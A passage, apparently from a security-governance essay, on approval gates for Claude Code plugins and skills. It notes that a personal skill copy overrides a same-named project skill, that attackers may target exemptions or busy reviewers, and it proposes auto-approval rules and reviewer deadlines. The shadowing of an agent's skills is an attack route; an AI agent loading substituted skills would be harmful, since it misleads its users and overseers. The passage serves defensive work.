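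A slow approval gate can also make an installation less safe. Instead of waiting a week for approval, a developer can copy the skill's folder into the personal skills directory in a few seconds. In Claude Code, that copy overrides any project skill of the same name, which the plugin's own version can't do. If developers copy skills to avoid the gate, it could therefore cause more of the substitutions it was supposed to prevent. The number of developers who would do this is unknown, but an organisation could use an inventory to get its own figure.

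Kapner accepts that review causes friction but still opposes exceptions, because an attacker will target whoever has one. This is a convincing reason not to exempt senior staff, but some plugins can still receive less scrutiny than others. An organisation can automatically approve a plugin from a permitted source if it passes the scan, adds no hooks or servers, and doesn't hide an existing skill or contradict a prohibition. The same rule would apply to everyone, and reviewers would have more time for the plugins that need review.

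For plugins on hold, the organisation should name a reviewer and set a deadline, such as one working day. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the request should go to someone else rather than being approved automatically, which would help an attacker who submits a plugin when the reviewers are busy.
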